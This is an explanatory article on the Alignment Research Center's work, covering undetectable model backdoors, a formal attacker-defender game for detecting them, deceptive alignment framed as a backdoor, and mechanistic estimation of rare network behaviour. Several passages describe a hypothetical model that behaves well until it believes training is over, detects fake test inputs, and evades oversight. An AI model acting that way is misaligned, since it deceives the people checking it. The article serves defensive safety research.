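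These results also limit anyone's ability to certify that a model is robust. Suppose a training method always produced models that no small change to an input could fool. If the method had an undetectable backdoor, somebody could make a model that looked just as robust, even though for every input some small change would fool it.

The bank has some defences that don't require detecting the backdoor. It can make several copies of each application, add different random noise to each copy, and combine the model's answers, which may stop the secret change from working. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the change can be, and a company that knows about the noise can plan for it.

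### A game between attacker and defender

ARC's interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares such a system to a backdoored copy of an honest one. The trigger is any input with clues that training is over. Developers may be unable to recognise a deceptive model by inspecting its weights, but they could still check whether each input is a trigger as it arrives.

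Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) turned this into a game between an attacker and a defender, which they presented at the Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference. The models are functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1, and they all belong to some class, such as decision trees of a given size. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
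2. A random draw from D picks the trigger x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but the probability that it differs from f on a random input from D can be at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more inputs from D.
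5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the original function, by rejecting the backdoored one, or if the attacker's f* broke the rules. Guessing wins half the time. A class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is drawn at random. An attacker who could pick the trigger would find two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

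It also matters that x* is drawn after the attacker chooses f. Suppose the class contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker could see x* first, it could choose the function whose only 1 is at x* as f, and one whose only 1 is at another random point as f*. This would remove an old backdoor instead of adding a new one. The two functions differ on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender sees a function with its 1 at a random point and an input that is almost certainly unrelated to that point, so the defender can only guess.

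### A defender with unlimited computing power

How small ε has to be depends on how flexible the class is. A class of functions "shatters" a set of inputs if it contains a function for every way of labelling the inputs with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule gives 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one. Rules of the form "output 1 if the number is between a and b" have a VC dimension of 2. They can label two numbers in all four ways but cannot give 1, 0, 1 to three numbers in order.

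Christiano and colleagues proved that if the VC dimension is d, the best possible defender loses with a probability proportional to dε, up to a maximum of ½. The defender can therefore win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The attack uses d inputs that the class shatters. Roughly, D gives them equal probability, f labels them at random, and f* differs from f only on the trigger. The two functions therefore disagree on an input drawn from D with probability 1/d. Changing one label of a random labelling gives another random labelling, so the defender can't tell whether it was given f or f*.

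When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can work out what the original function would have output on a suspicious input. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function it has received, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. The chance that these examples include any input on which f and f* differ is at most 1/5. The defender repeats this many times with new examples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the received function's output, the defender rejects.

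With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 examples, and the defender provably has at most about a 1.5% chance of losing. The prediction method used in the proof takes exponential time. The paper also gives a defence that does almost as well by averaging over functions similar to the one received.

For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights. ARC reasoned that if the number of training examples grows in line with the number of weights, a deceptive model with ε well above 1/d would misbehave many times during training, and training would correct it. A defender should be able to catch any deceptive models that remain, at least in principle.

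ARC did not think the voting defence would work on deceptive models, though. The defence relies on the trigger being absent from new random examples, but a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by careful reasoning, not by a random draw. New models trained to imitate it might also become deceptive for the same reasons.

### A defender with limited computing power

A practical defender has to finish in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if such a defender can reach any desired confidence once ε is below one divided by some polynomial in n and 1/δ. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the vote.

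Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable against backdoors if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. This result holds even when the original and backdoored circuits differ on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

A defender with unlimited computing power could use the voting defence here. Circuits that take a million bits to describe have a VC dimension of at most a million, so with n = 100 this defender would lose less than once in 10²² games. A polynomial-time defender, however, can do only negligibly better than guessing.

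The proof starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. For some of these functions one can make a "punctured" key, which gives the right output on every input except one and reveals nothing useful about the missing output. The original circuit f is a scrambled version of such a function. The proof compares it with f* in two steps:

- **Replace the key.** Imagine a circuit that uses a key punctured at the trigger and stores the missing output separately. It agrees with the original on every input, so iO guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart.
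- **Flip the stored output.** This gives f*. Anyone who could notice the change could also distinguish the missing output from a random bit, which the punctured key makes infeasible.

No efficient defender can detect either step, so none can distinguish f from f*. ARC noted that another cryptographic tool, a private puncturable pseudorandom function, might work in place of iO. If it does, efficient defenders could still fail even if every iO method turned out to be insecure.

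The theorem covers all polynomial-size circuits, including very deep ones. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a defender can efficiently protect shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn such circuits from examples, so the voting defence is not available.

### Looking at the mechanism

The paper has one natural example, decision trees, where a defender does well without learning anything. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If D is uniform and the number of leaves is polynomial in n, the defender can run the tree once on the suspicious input and reject the input if the leaf is too deep.

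For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,024 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. A random input reaches any given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so it reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,024 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The two trees give different outputs on every input that reaches both leaves. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, and this fraction can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 40. If a is below 20, as it nearly always is, b must be above 20. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more, and will rarely be wrong.

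Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computed its output. In ARC's plan, such defences are the counterpart of heuristic explanations. Mechanistic defences could handle deceptive alignment better than voting does, because the part of a model that detects whether it is in training might be active on triggers and inactive on most other inputs.

A natural extension to Boolean formulas would check whether the suspicious input sends an unusual combination of values into any gate. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from a simple two-bit formula on only one input, yet every gate receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time on random inputs. A more obvious version of the same formula has a part that outputs 1 only on extremely rare inputs, which would reveal the backdoor. The rewriting uses the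 distributive law from school algebra and no cryptography. A defender could perhaps rewrite formulas into a revealing form before checking them, but the paper does not give a general method.

### Does gradient descent hide structure?

Christiano and colleagues thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce anything like the circuits in their theorem. They found it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the informal sense of being hard for people to understand, as most networks already are.

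People may fail to understand a network because it is large and untidy, even if a suitable algorithm could analyse it. The cryptographic proofs rely on a random secret that the defender never sees. Training starts from random weights, but there is no obvious reason why they would end up serving as that secret.

Experiments so far do not separate these two kinds of difficulty. For example, none of the anomaly detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* worked on every task. Nobody had scrambled those models, so a detector can fail even when no cryptography is involved.

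ARC's plan would train a model by rewarding it for lowering its estimated chance of catastrophe. The model could lower the estimate by becoming safer, or by developing dangerous behaviour that the estimator misses. The estimator therefore has to withstand a training process that effectively searches for its weaknesses, even without a human attacker.

### Watching the training run

ARC's answer is to build the explanation while the network is training. The defender in the circuit theorem could easily spot the trigger if they had the attacker's original key. AI developers are in a better position than this defender, because they can record the training data, the random numbers and every change to the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes that whenever the model learns a new fact, that fact should also go into the estimator's advice. Extracting all these facts from the finished model might be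 infeasible, but according to the post, extracting them during training is likely possible.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* formalises this plan, with an explaining algorithm that runs alongside training and uses a similar amount of computation. ARC's 2022 argument that this much computation is enough starts with random search. If developers found a model by trying random weights until some worked, a random search for an explanation the same size as the model would take no longer. If they improved the model through a series of small random changes, each change should need only an equally small change to the explanation. ARC considered gradient descent harder to analyse but thought it very plausible that the argument would apply there too.

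ARC's plan is meant for a world where it is infeasible to search the finished code for the original circuit and the random bits used to scramble it. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could do that search and nobody would need to watch the training, so the agenda is not the "bet on P=NP" that it sounded like to one commenter on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026).

The loan example shows that monitoring has to start before training, because it cannot reveal structure that is already hidden when it starts. In the version with random Fourier features, the company chooses the random numbers dishonestly and then trains the model honestly, so the bank could follow every step of training and see nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together so that one honest party is enough. The same problem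 could arise if developers start from a model that somebody else trained, or if an attacker has planted examples in the data.

This may not matter much for a company that trains its own model from scratch. *Competing with sampling* requires accuracy on average over the random numbers used in training, so it does not have to cover numbers chosen by an attacker. The plan offers less to outsiders who receive only the finished weights, because they would also need an explanation from whoever did the training and might be unable to check it. ARC gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random sets of weights and keeps one with an extremely high average output. An explainer that observed the search can report that the weights are unusual in this way, but it may have no short proof, so the estimator has to accept the report without one.

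ARC has not proved that watching training is enough. It has suggested a version of the backdoor game in which the defender can see all of the attacker's computation, but its 2024 paper does not analyse that version. A complete record of training is also not itself an explanation. It might contain trillions of small weight changes, and an algorithm would still have to work out which of them belong to the same mechanism and turn them into useful advice.

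*A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and passing it to an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a network computes, but he gives less than even odds that they can be found without much more difficulty than the network itself.

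## Can analysis of a network's weights match random sampling?

For its first few years, ARC had no fixed standard for how accurate its estimates of a network's behaviour had to be. It could list properties that an estimator should have and count bits of surprise, but neither showed how close its methods were to being useful. In 2025 it chose random sampling as its benchmark. ARC now aims to show that analysing a network's weights gives estimates at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computation.

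### Why sampling is the rival

Neyman, who set out the new goal in *Competing with sampling*, wrote that ARC's research was moving faster in 2025 than at any time since 2022, mostly because of this change. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk to other safety researchers, Hilton (2025) explained that ARC had earlier proposed formal requirements for an explanation, but it was hard to say why any particular requirement was necessary. If an explanation is defined as whatever lets an algorithm make accurate estimates, its purpose is clear and its quality can be measured. ARC had also found, in experiments on small language models, that sophisticated kinds of sampling did better than its own attempts to use the models' internals, and it went back to simpler networks.

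Sampling is the obvious baseline because developers already use it for almost everything, including estimating the loss during training. It works on any program, even one that nobody understands. When the outputs of N random runs are averaged, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) compare estimating a network's expected output with finding the area under a curve. Testing random points gives an estimate of the area, but using a formula is far quicker when one exists.

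Sampling does worst on rare events, which may never appear in any feasible number of runs. Each run may also be slow, because it includes whatever system checks the output. ARC imagines this system as several advanced AI models working together to investigate a single answer.

### Three conditions

ARC illustrates the possible gain with a checker that flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds for one random input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to see one. But estimating the probability of each condition separately takes only about 3 million runs, a million per condition.

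These numbers of runs would produce each event about once on average, which is enough only for a very rough estimate. Reducing the error in each estimate to about 10% would take 100 times as many runs with either method, so direct sampling would still need about 300 billion times as many runs as the alternative.

Hilton described how such conditions might arise. Suppose a model behaves well until it believes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but it might detect a mistake, such as an unlikely president. Inside the model, one unit might check the president's name and two others might check other details. If the testers filled in these details at random, they might never produce a newspaper that passed all three checks. An algorithm that read the weights could still find that passing all three would lead to bad behaviour, and estimate how likely a random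 newspaper was to pass.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives a reliable estimate only if the conditions are independent. Suppose that in one case in ten million, something makes all three conditions true at once. The chance of a catastrophe is then at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred billion times the estimate, and testing the conditions separately would not reveal this. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, by a visiting physicist, compares the approach to bridge building. Engineers argue that a bridge is safe by giving physical reasons, with numbers, for expecting it to survive heat, storms and heavy traffic, rather than by pointing out that bridges rarely collapse.

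### The matching sampling principle

ARC turned this idea into a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle (MSP). Let M_θ be a network with architecture M and weights θ, together with any checker attached to it. It takes a string x of n random bits and outputs a number, and the task is to estimate the average output, E[M_θ(x)]. To handle realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, M_θ can include a generative model that produces them from the random bits.

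In the first version of the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights θ has an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. Given this explanation, G meets three requirements for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. It takes no longer than some constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is no worse than sampling's:

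   (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].

3. It is mechanistic.

The left side of the inequality is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth. The right side is the squared error expected from averaging 1/ε² random runs. For example, if ε is 0.01, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs take. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is ¼, so the squared error can be at most 0.000025, which is an error of half a percentage point.

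The explanation, π, is a string of bits in no particular format. It might specify which correlations between units the estimator should track when it doesn't have time to track them all. ARC limits the length of π partly because it hopes to learn π alongside the weights, and partly because it would consider it an outrageous coincidence if an object's structure took many more bits to explain than the object took to write down.

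### Why ARC expects a match

Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a Boolean circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on half of its inputs, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the circuit's 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin tosses, a gap this large would be about 22 trillion standard deviations, so some structure must account for it.

Treating a circuit's gates as independent can give the wrong average when several of them share an input, as in the three-input circuit in ARC's 2022 paper. Given an explanation that identifies the shared input, the estimator can correct its figure without running the circuit.

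Alternatively, only the first ten input bits might affect the output. That leaves just 1,024 different cases, and 49% of them could easily give a 1 by chance. Here the explanation is that the other 90 bits don't matter, so the estimator only has to check the 1,024 cases.

The ten-bit circuit also shows why ARC claims only to match sampling in general. With time for 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the cases and assume that the rest are split evenly between 0 and 1. If the outputs are like coin tosses, its expected squared error is about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for sampling. This fourfold improvement is much smaller than the gain in the example with three conditions. Once an explanation has accounted for all the structure, the rest is effectively random, and checking cases is the only way to learn about it.

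ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure and a mechanistic estimator can use it. The inequality alone doesn't guarantee this, since an estimator that only ever equalled sampling would also satisfy it.

### When the advice contains the answer

The first version of the principle has a loophole. The average output is a single number, so the explanation can just contain that number and the estimator can output it. This would meet the requirements on time and accuracy without describing any structure.

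ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, a context c, which is drawn at random after the explanation has been fixed. The estimator sees c and has to estimate the average over x for that context. The requirement on accuracy becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

Both sides are now averages over all contexts. In chess, for example, c could be a starting position and x the random choices that two programs make during a game. The explanation would have to help predict how often one program beats the other from a position picked at random. If the context has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, too many for the explanation to list an answer for each.

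ARC asks for accuracy on average over contexts because a context could itself encode a program, and no explanation written in advance could cover the hardest program someone might choose. Even with contexts, a short list of answers can serve as the explanation if the network ignores the context or there are only a few possible contexts. The principle is therefore most meaningful for architectures where the context changes the answer in many different ways.

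### Explanations that someone can find

ARC's plan to build the explanation during training has its own version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random bit string s into weights. For every such T, there should be an explaining algorithm that turns the same s into an explanation, in at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. The inequality is the same as before, except that both sides are also averaged over s.

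If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total time doubles. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". The formal statement would also allow explaining to take ten times as long as training, so ARC hopes for a doubling but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

The estimator has to use this explanation without checking it. ARC considered requiring explanations that can be checked, but that would multiply the time the estimator needs by the length of θ. For a network with a billion weights, it could take a billion times longer to run.

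The versions differ mainly in where the weights come from and what help the estimator gets:

| Version | Weights | Explanation | Method to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | Any weights, including the worst case | The most helpful one of the permitted length | Random sampling |
| Train and explain | Produced by a training algorithm | Built during training at similar cost | Random sampling |
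| Random networks | Drawn at random | None | Random sampling |
| Stronger conjecture | Any, with a record of how they were selected | Drawn from that record | Any estimation method |

For random networks, the weights are the context, so the explanation cannot depend on them. ARC has met the standard for some such problems, including wide random MLPs.

The most general case replaces the network with a machine that can run any program for up to a million steps. An estimator that worked for this machine would work for every architecture, because any network can be written as a program. If the programs are drawn at random and the estimator gets no advice, its answer must still approach the right one for every program as the estimator is given more time. ARC thinks the estimator would probably have to search systematically for structure. ARC has also stated the principle without ε, by comparing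 the estimator with a single run. Treating the average of m runs as one larger program almost recovers the original version.

The stronger conjecture, which Wu and colleagues trace to *Competing with sampling*, is that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the training history or whatever other process selected the weights. They reason that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. If they are right, one could predict how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strengths and weaknesses, without playing any games. Christiano goes further in *Returning to ARC*, where he says ARC believes that, for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than those of the best empirical method.

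### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimate is deductive in the sense of ARC's 2022 paper, meaning that it follows from the structure of a computation without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

ARC gives an example in which an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0 and provides no other information. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs determine the output for those 100 inputs but are no reason to change the estimate of 0 for the others. With n = 100, the result is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

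If the network outputs 1 on every input, this answer is almost as wrong as possible. It also fails the accuracy requirement, because the variance is zero and the inequality then allows no error. ARC responds that such a network must have a short explanation, and that the estimator should reach 1 only after receiving it. The principle therefore depends on the same belief as the no-coincidence conjecture, that very surprising behaviour always has a reason.

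In *A Mike's-Eye View*, Winer takes an example from number theory. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. From 1 to 10, it is +1 for 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10, and −1 for the other five. The task is to estimate its average over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

Suppose someone calculates λ for 1,000 of these numbers and the results add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and gives 0.04. Winer's mechanistic estimator is based on the presumption that λ is +1 half of the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. Its estimate starts at 0, and each result changes only the term for that number. It therefore divides 40 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004. The 1,000 numbers can be chosen at random, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the rest being like them.

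In a June 2026 footnote, Winer wrote that the lack of correlation was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers using AI proved the hypothesis that November. It is equivalent to a bound on the sum of the values of λ up to x. For any δ > 0, the absolute value of that sum is at most some constant times x^(½+δ). The total of x coin tosses, counted as +1 and −1, is typically about x^½, so the sum is nearly as small as it would be if the values were random, but this does not show that the values are independent.

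A sum can be small even when its terms are closely related, as they are here. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) is always −λ(i). Once λ(i) is known, λ(2i), λ(4i) and so on follow immediately, but an estimator that treats the values as unrelated will miss this. Winer allows for such cases. If the values turn out not to be independent, he expects there to be an argument that someone could give the estimator as advice.

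The bound supports the starting estimate of 0. If the sum is about the square root of 2³⁰, the average is within about 0.00003 of 0, and sampling would need around a billion runs to get that close. But the bound involves an unspecified constant, so it does not guarantee this for 2³⁰ in particular.

Winer's rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour, and he applies it to every part of a model. If two units are correlated on 100 inputs, the designer of a mechanistic estimator can't assume from this that they are correlated in general. By this rule, ARC's calculation with three conditions is not fully mechanistic, because it estimates the probability of each condition by sampling.

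Winer makes an exception for the world outside the model. No analysis of the weights will show how often people ask for help with their homework, so developers have to learn this from data. He considers this safe because nothing has optimised the world to look good, unless someone has tampered with the data. The model is different because gradient descent has optimised it to look good, and possibly to fool people.

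### Does the missing definition matter?

Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be trivial, because sampling itself would satisfy it. ARC cannot define the word, and nobody can prove or refute the principle in general until someone does.

Hilton said ARC's researchers can confidently classify most algorithms and few borderline cases remain, but he acknowledged that outsiders could not yet check these judgements against a definition. ARC's informal descriptions also differ. *Competing with sampling* suggests, as a rough guide, that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling, while Winer allows random choices of what to check. AIcrowd's *problem setup*, a guide for entrants to ARC's 2026 contest, describes mechanistic estimation as using mathematical properties of the network "instead of running forward passes". That description would exclude the estimator that returned 100/2ⁿ,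 since it ran the network 100 times.

The contest avoids the problem by scoring only accuracy within a fixed compute budget. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, entrants can use sampling, analysis of the weights or both. A high score therefore doesn't show that a method is mechanistic. ARC's separate prizes for algorithmic contributions favour mechanistic methods, but the guidelines leave the decision to ARC's discretion.

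A method can beat ordinary sampling by a wide margin and still rely on generalising from tested inputs to untested ones. Importance sampling, for example, draws inputs from a distribution in which a rare event is more common, then corrects for the change. It can be far more efficient than ordinary sampling, and it was the most accurate approach in ARC's language model experiments.

The missing definition of "mechanistic" matters much less for a particular algorithm, because anyone can measure its error and running time and read its code to see whether it samples. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that never runs the network, so it counts as mechanistic under any of these descriptions.

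Failures are harder to interpret, although Christiano calls ARC's agenda a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". If an estimator does worse than sampling on a trained network, ARC can conclude that the explanation was incomplete, and there is no independent test of completeness. Random networks are a fairer test because the estimator is given no explanation, so a failure can't be attributed to an incomplete one.

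## Which estimation problems have been solved so far?

ARC's mechanistic estimates match or beat sampling on several problems with random weights, but they do so for only a few fully trained networks, all of them tiny. ARC tested several methods on small trained language models in 2024, before it turned to random weights.

### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced low probability estimation (LPE), the problem of estimating how often a model gives an output too rare to turn up in samples. Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a score to each of the 48,262 tokens that could come next. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would get the highest score when the input was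 random text of a given kind, such as Spanish words or scraps of Python code.

The chosen tokens were the models' top-ranked outputs for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton measured the true frequencies by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

Two of their four methods were forms of importance sampling. Suppose the model ranks a token first only when the input ends in a certain word, which happens once in a million inputs. Importance sampling could put that word at the end of half the inputs and count each success as 0.000002 instead of 1. The average is still one in a million, but successes are now common. One version picked each input token separately, favouring tokens that should raise the target's score. The other changed one token at a time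 in a random walk, so it could also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

The other two methods did not look for inputs that produce the rare token. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) runs the model on n random inputs and records its internal values just before the final scores are computed. It splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then applies the presumption of independence by combining every first part with every second part. With n = 65,536, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the fraction of them that would give the target token the highest score. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

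Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD, which beat the bell-curve method. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token, which is about all that ordinary sampling could do with this much compute. The random-walk version of importance sampling did best on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on how tokens interact. Both versions used the model's gradients to guide the search, although importance sampling is often called a black-box approach.

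Wu and Hilton still saw reasons to work on methods like QLD. Importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, which can be infeasible. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, so it would not give developers a new way to make failures rarer.

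Wu and Hilton's experiments covered only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent. Their main scoring rule penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Scoring the methods by the squared error in the logarithm of the probability gave essentially the same results. Under either rule, an estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often gave zero because it found no input that produced the output. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers would not know in practice.

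Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero, so they did not need the adjustment. They also added their own method, which approaches a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion could take nine stages, with a tenth of the candidates passing each one. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better than their method because its estimates tend to be too high.

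Importance sampling's lead in 2024 was therefore partly due to the adjustment. But these results do not support mechanistic estimation either, because QLD and the new method both fit a description to sampled internal values and assume that it holds for other inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View* rules out this approach.

### Random half-spaces

In 2025 ARC turned to problems with random numbers in place of trained weights. The first was to estimate the overlap of random half-spaces. A flat boundary through the origin divides space into two half-spaces, and an arrow v perpendicular to the boundary picks out the one containing every point x whose dot product v·x is at least zero. Given k random arrows in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the probability that a random point is in all k half-spaces. This is also the probability that all k units of a one-layer network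 are active at once.

The answer is easy to work out in two dimensions. If two arrows are 60° apart, the halves overlap in 120° of the full 360°, so the probability is 1/3. The presumption of independence gives ½ × ½ = 1/4, because it does not account for the angle between the arrows.

The algorithm in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* adds one half-space at a time and keeps a polynomial as a running summary. Let hₜ(x) be 1 if x is in half-space t and 0 otherwise.

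1. Start with the constant function 1.
2. Multiply it by h₁ and replace the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, meaning the one with the smallest average squared difference over random points.
3. Multiply that polynomial by h₂ and simplify again, then continue through all k half-spaces.
4. Return the exact average of the last polynomial.

x can be treated as normally distributed because only its direction affects the answer. When d = 1, the closest polynomial to h₁ is ½ + 0.399(v₁·x), and the average of its product with h₂ is ¼ + 0.159(v₁·v₂). If the arrows are 60° apart, v₁·v₂ is ½, so the estimate is 0.330. With d = 3 it would be 0.333, which is correct to three decimal places.

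In many dimensions, two random arrows are usually almost at right angles, with a dot product of around 1/√n. The higher-degree terms involve higher powers of this small number, so a low degree is often enough. ARC chose d as the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², the number of runs that sampling would use. For example, with 100 dimensions and 10,000 runs, d is 2. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has on the order of nᵈ coefficients, so the summary has roughly as many numbers as sampling has runs.

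The difficult part was doing each update quickly enough. ARC did this by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. If z has a standard normal distribution, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials has an average of zero. An algorithm can therefore drop the high-degree terms without recalculating the others, and the remaining terms form the closest low-degree polynomial.

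ARC could also handle some cases where the arrows favour one direction, but not arrows drawn from an arbitrary normal distribution. It had no solution for arrows chosen by a learning algorithm.

### Other random products

A point x is in every half-space exactly when h₁(x) × h₂(x) × … × hₖ(x) equals 1. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (May 2026) extends the method to other problems of estimating the average of a product of random factors.

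One of these problems is to estimate how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a random 3-CNF formula. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations, and it holds if at least one of the three is true in every clause. A single clause holds for 7/8 of assignments. Two clauses with no variables in common both hold for 49/64 of them, or 76.6%. The clauses "a or b or c" and "a or d or e" share a variable, so both hold slightly more often, for 25/32 of assignments, or 78.1%. A long formula has many such overlaps, and the algorithm has to select which ones to track.

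The general method repeatedly multiplies in the next factor, then simplifies the result before it grows too large. Because the remaining factors come from a known distribution, linear algebra can rank patterns in x by how strongly those factors are likely to depend on them. The algorithm keeps the top-ranked patterns, and the highest-ranked pattern it drops determines how large the error can be. This works when the problem has enough symmetry to calculate the ranking in advance.

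The permanent of a matrix also fits this form. It is a sum of terms, each a product of entries, one from every row and column, so it equals the average term multiplied by the number of terms. In its 2025 post, ARC counted permanents of random matrices with entries −1 and 1 among the problems it had solved. According to the 2026 post, matching sampling on these is trivial because any two terms are uncorrelated. The permanent of a 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, which mostly cancel out. Always estimating the average term as 0 typically gives an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and sampling would need about as many terms as the permanent contains to do as well.

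When the entries are 0 and 1, no term is negative, so the terms cannot cancel. ARC has not matched sampling on these permanents.

| Problem | One factor in the product | ARC's result compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random half-spaces | 1 if the point is in the half-space, otherwise 0 | Roughly equal or better |
| Random 3-CNF formulas | 1 if the clause holds, otherwise 0 | Roughly equal or better |
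| Permanents with entries −1 and 1 | One entry of the matrix | Trivial to match |
| Permanents with entries 0 and 1 | One entry of the matrix | Worse |

"Roughly" here means ignoring logarithmic factors in the running time. Winer found a second algorithm for 3-CNF formulas, based on simulating random walks. It also works for some products whose factors are not fully random, as long as certain plus and minus signs in them are random.

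### From one unit to many layers

For random MLPs, ARC uses cumulant propagation. A single unit shows the idea. The unit outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, a function called ReLU. If z has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is

∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The average squared output is ½, so the variance is ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. Sampling would need about 341,000 runs to estimate the mean with a typical error of 0.001, while the formula gives it exactly. For a normal input with any mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x.

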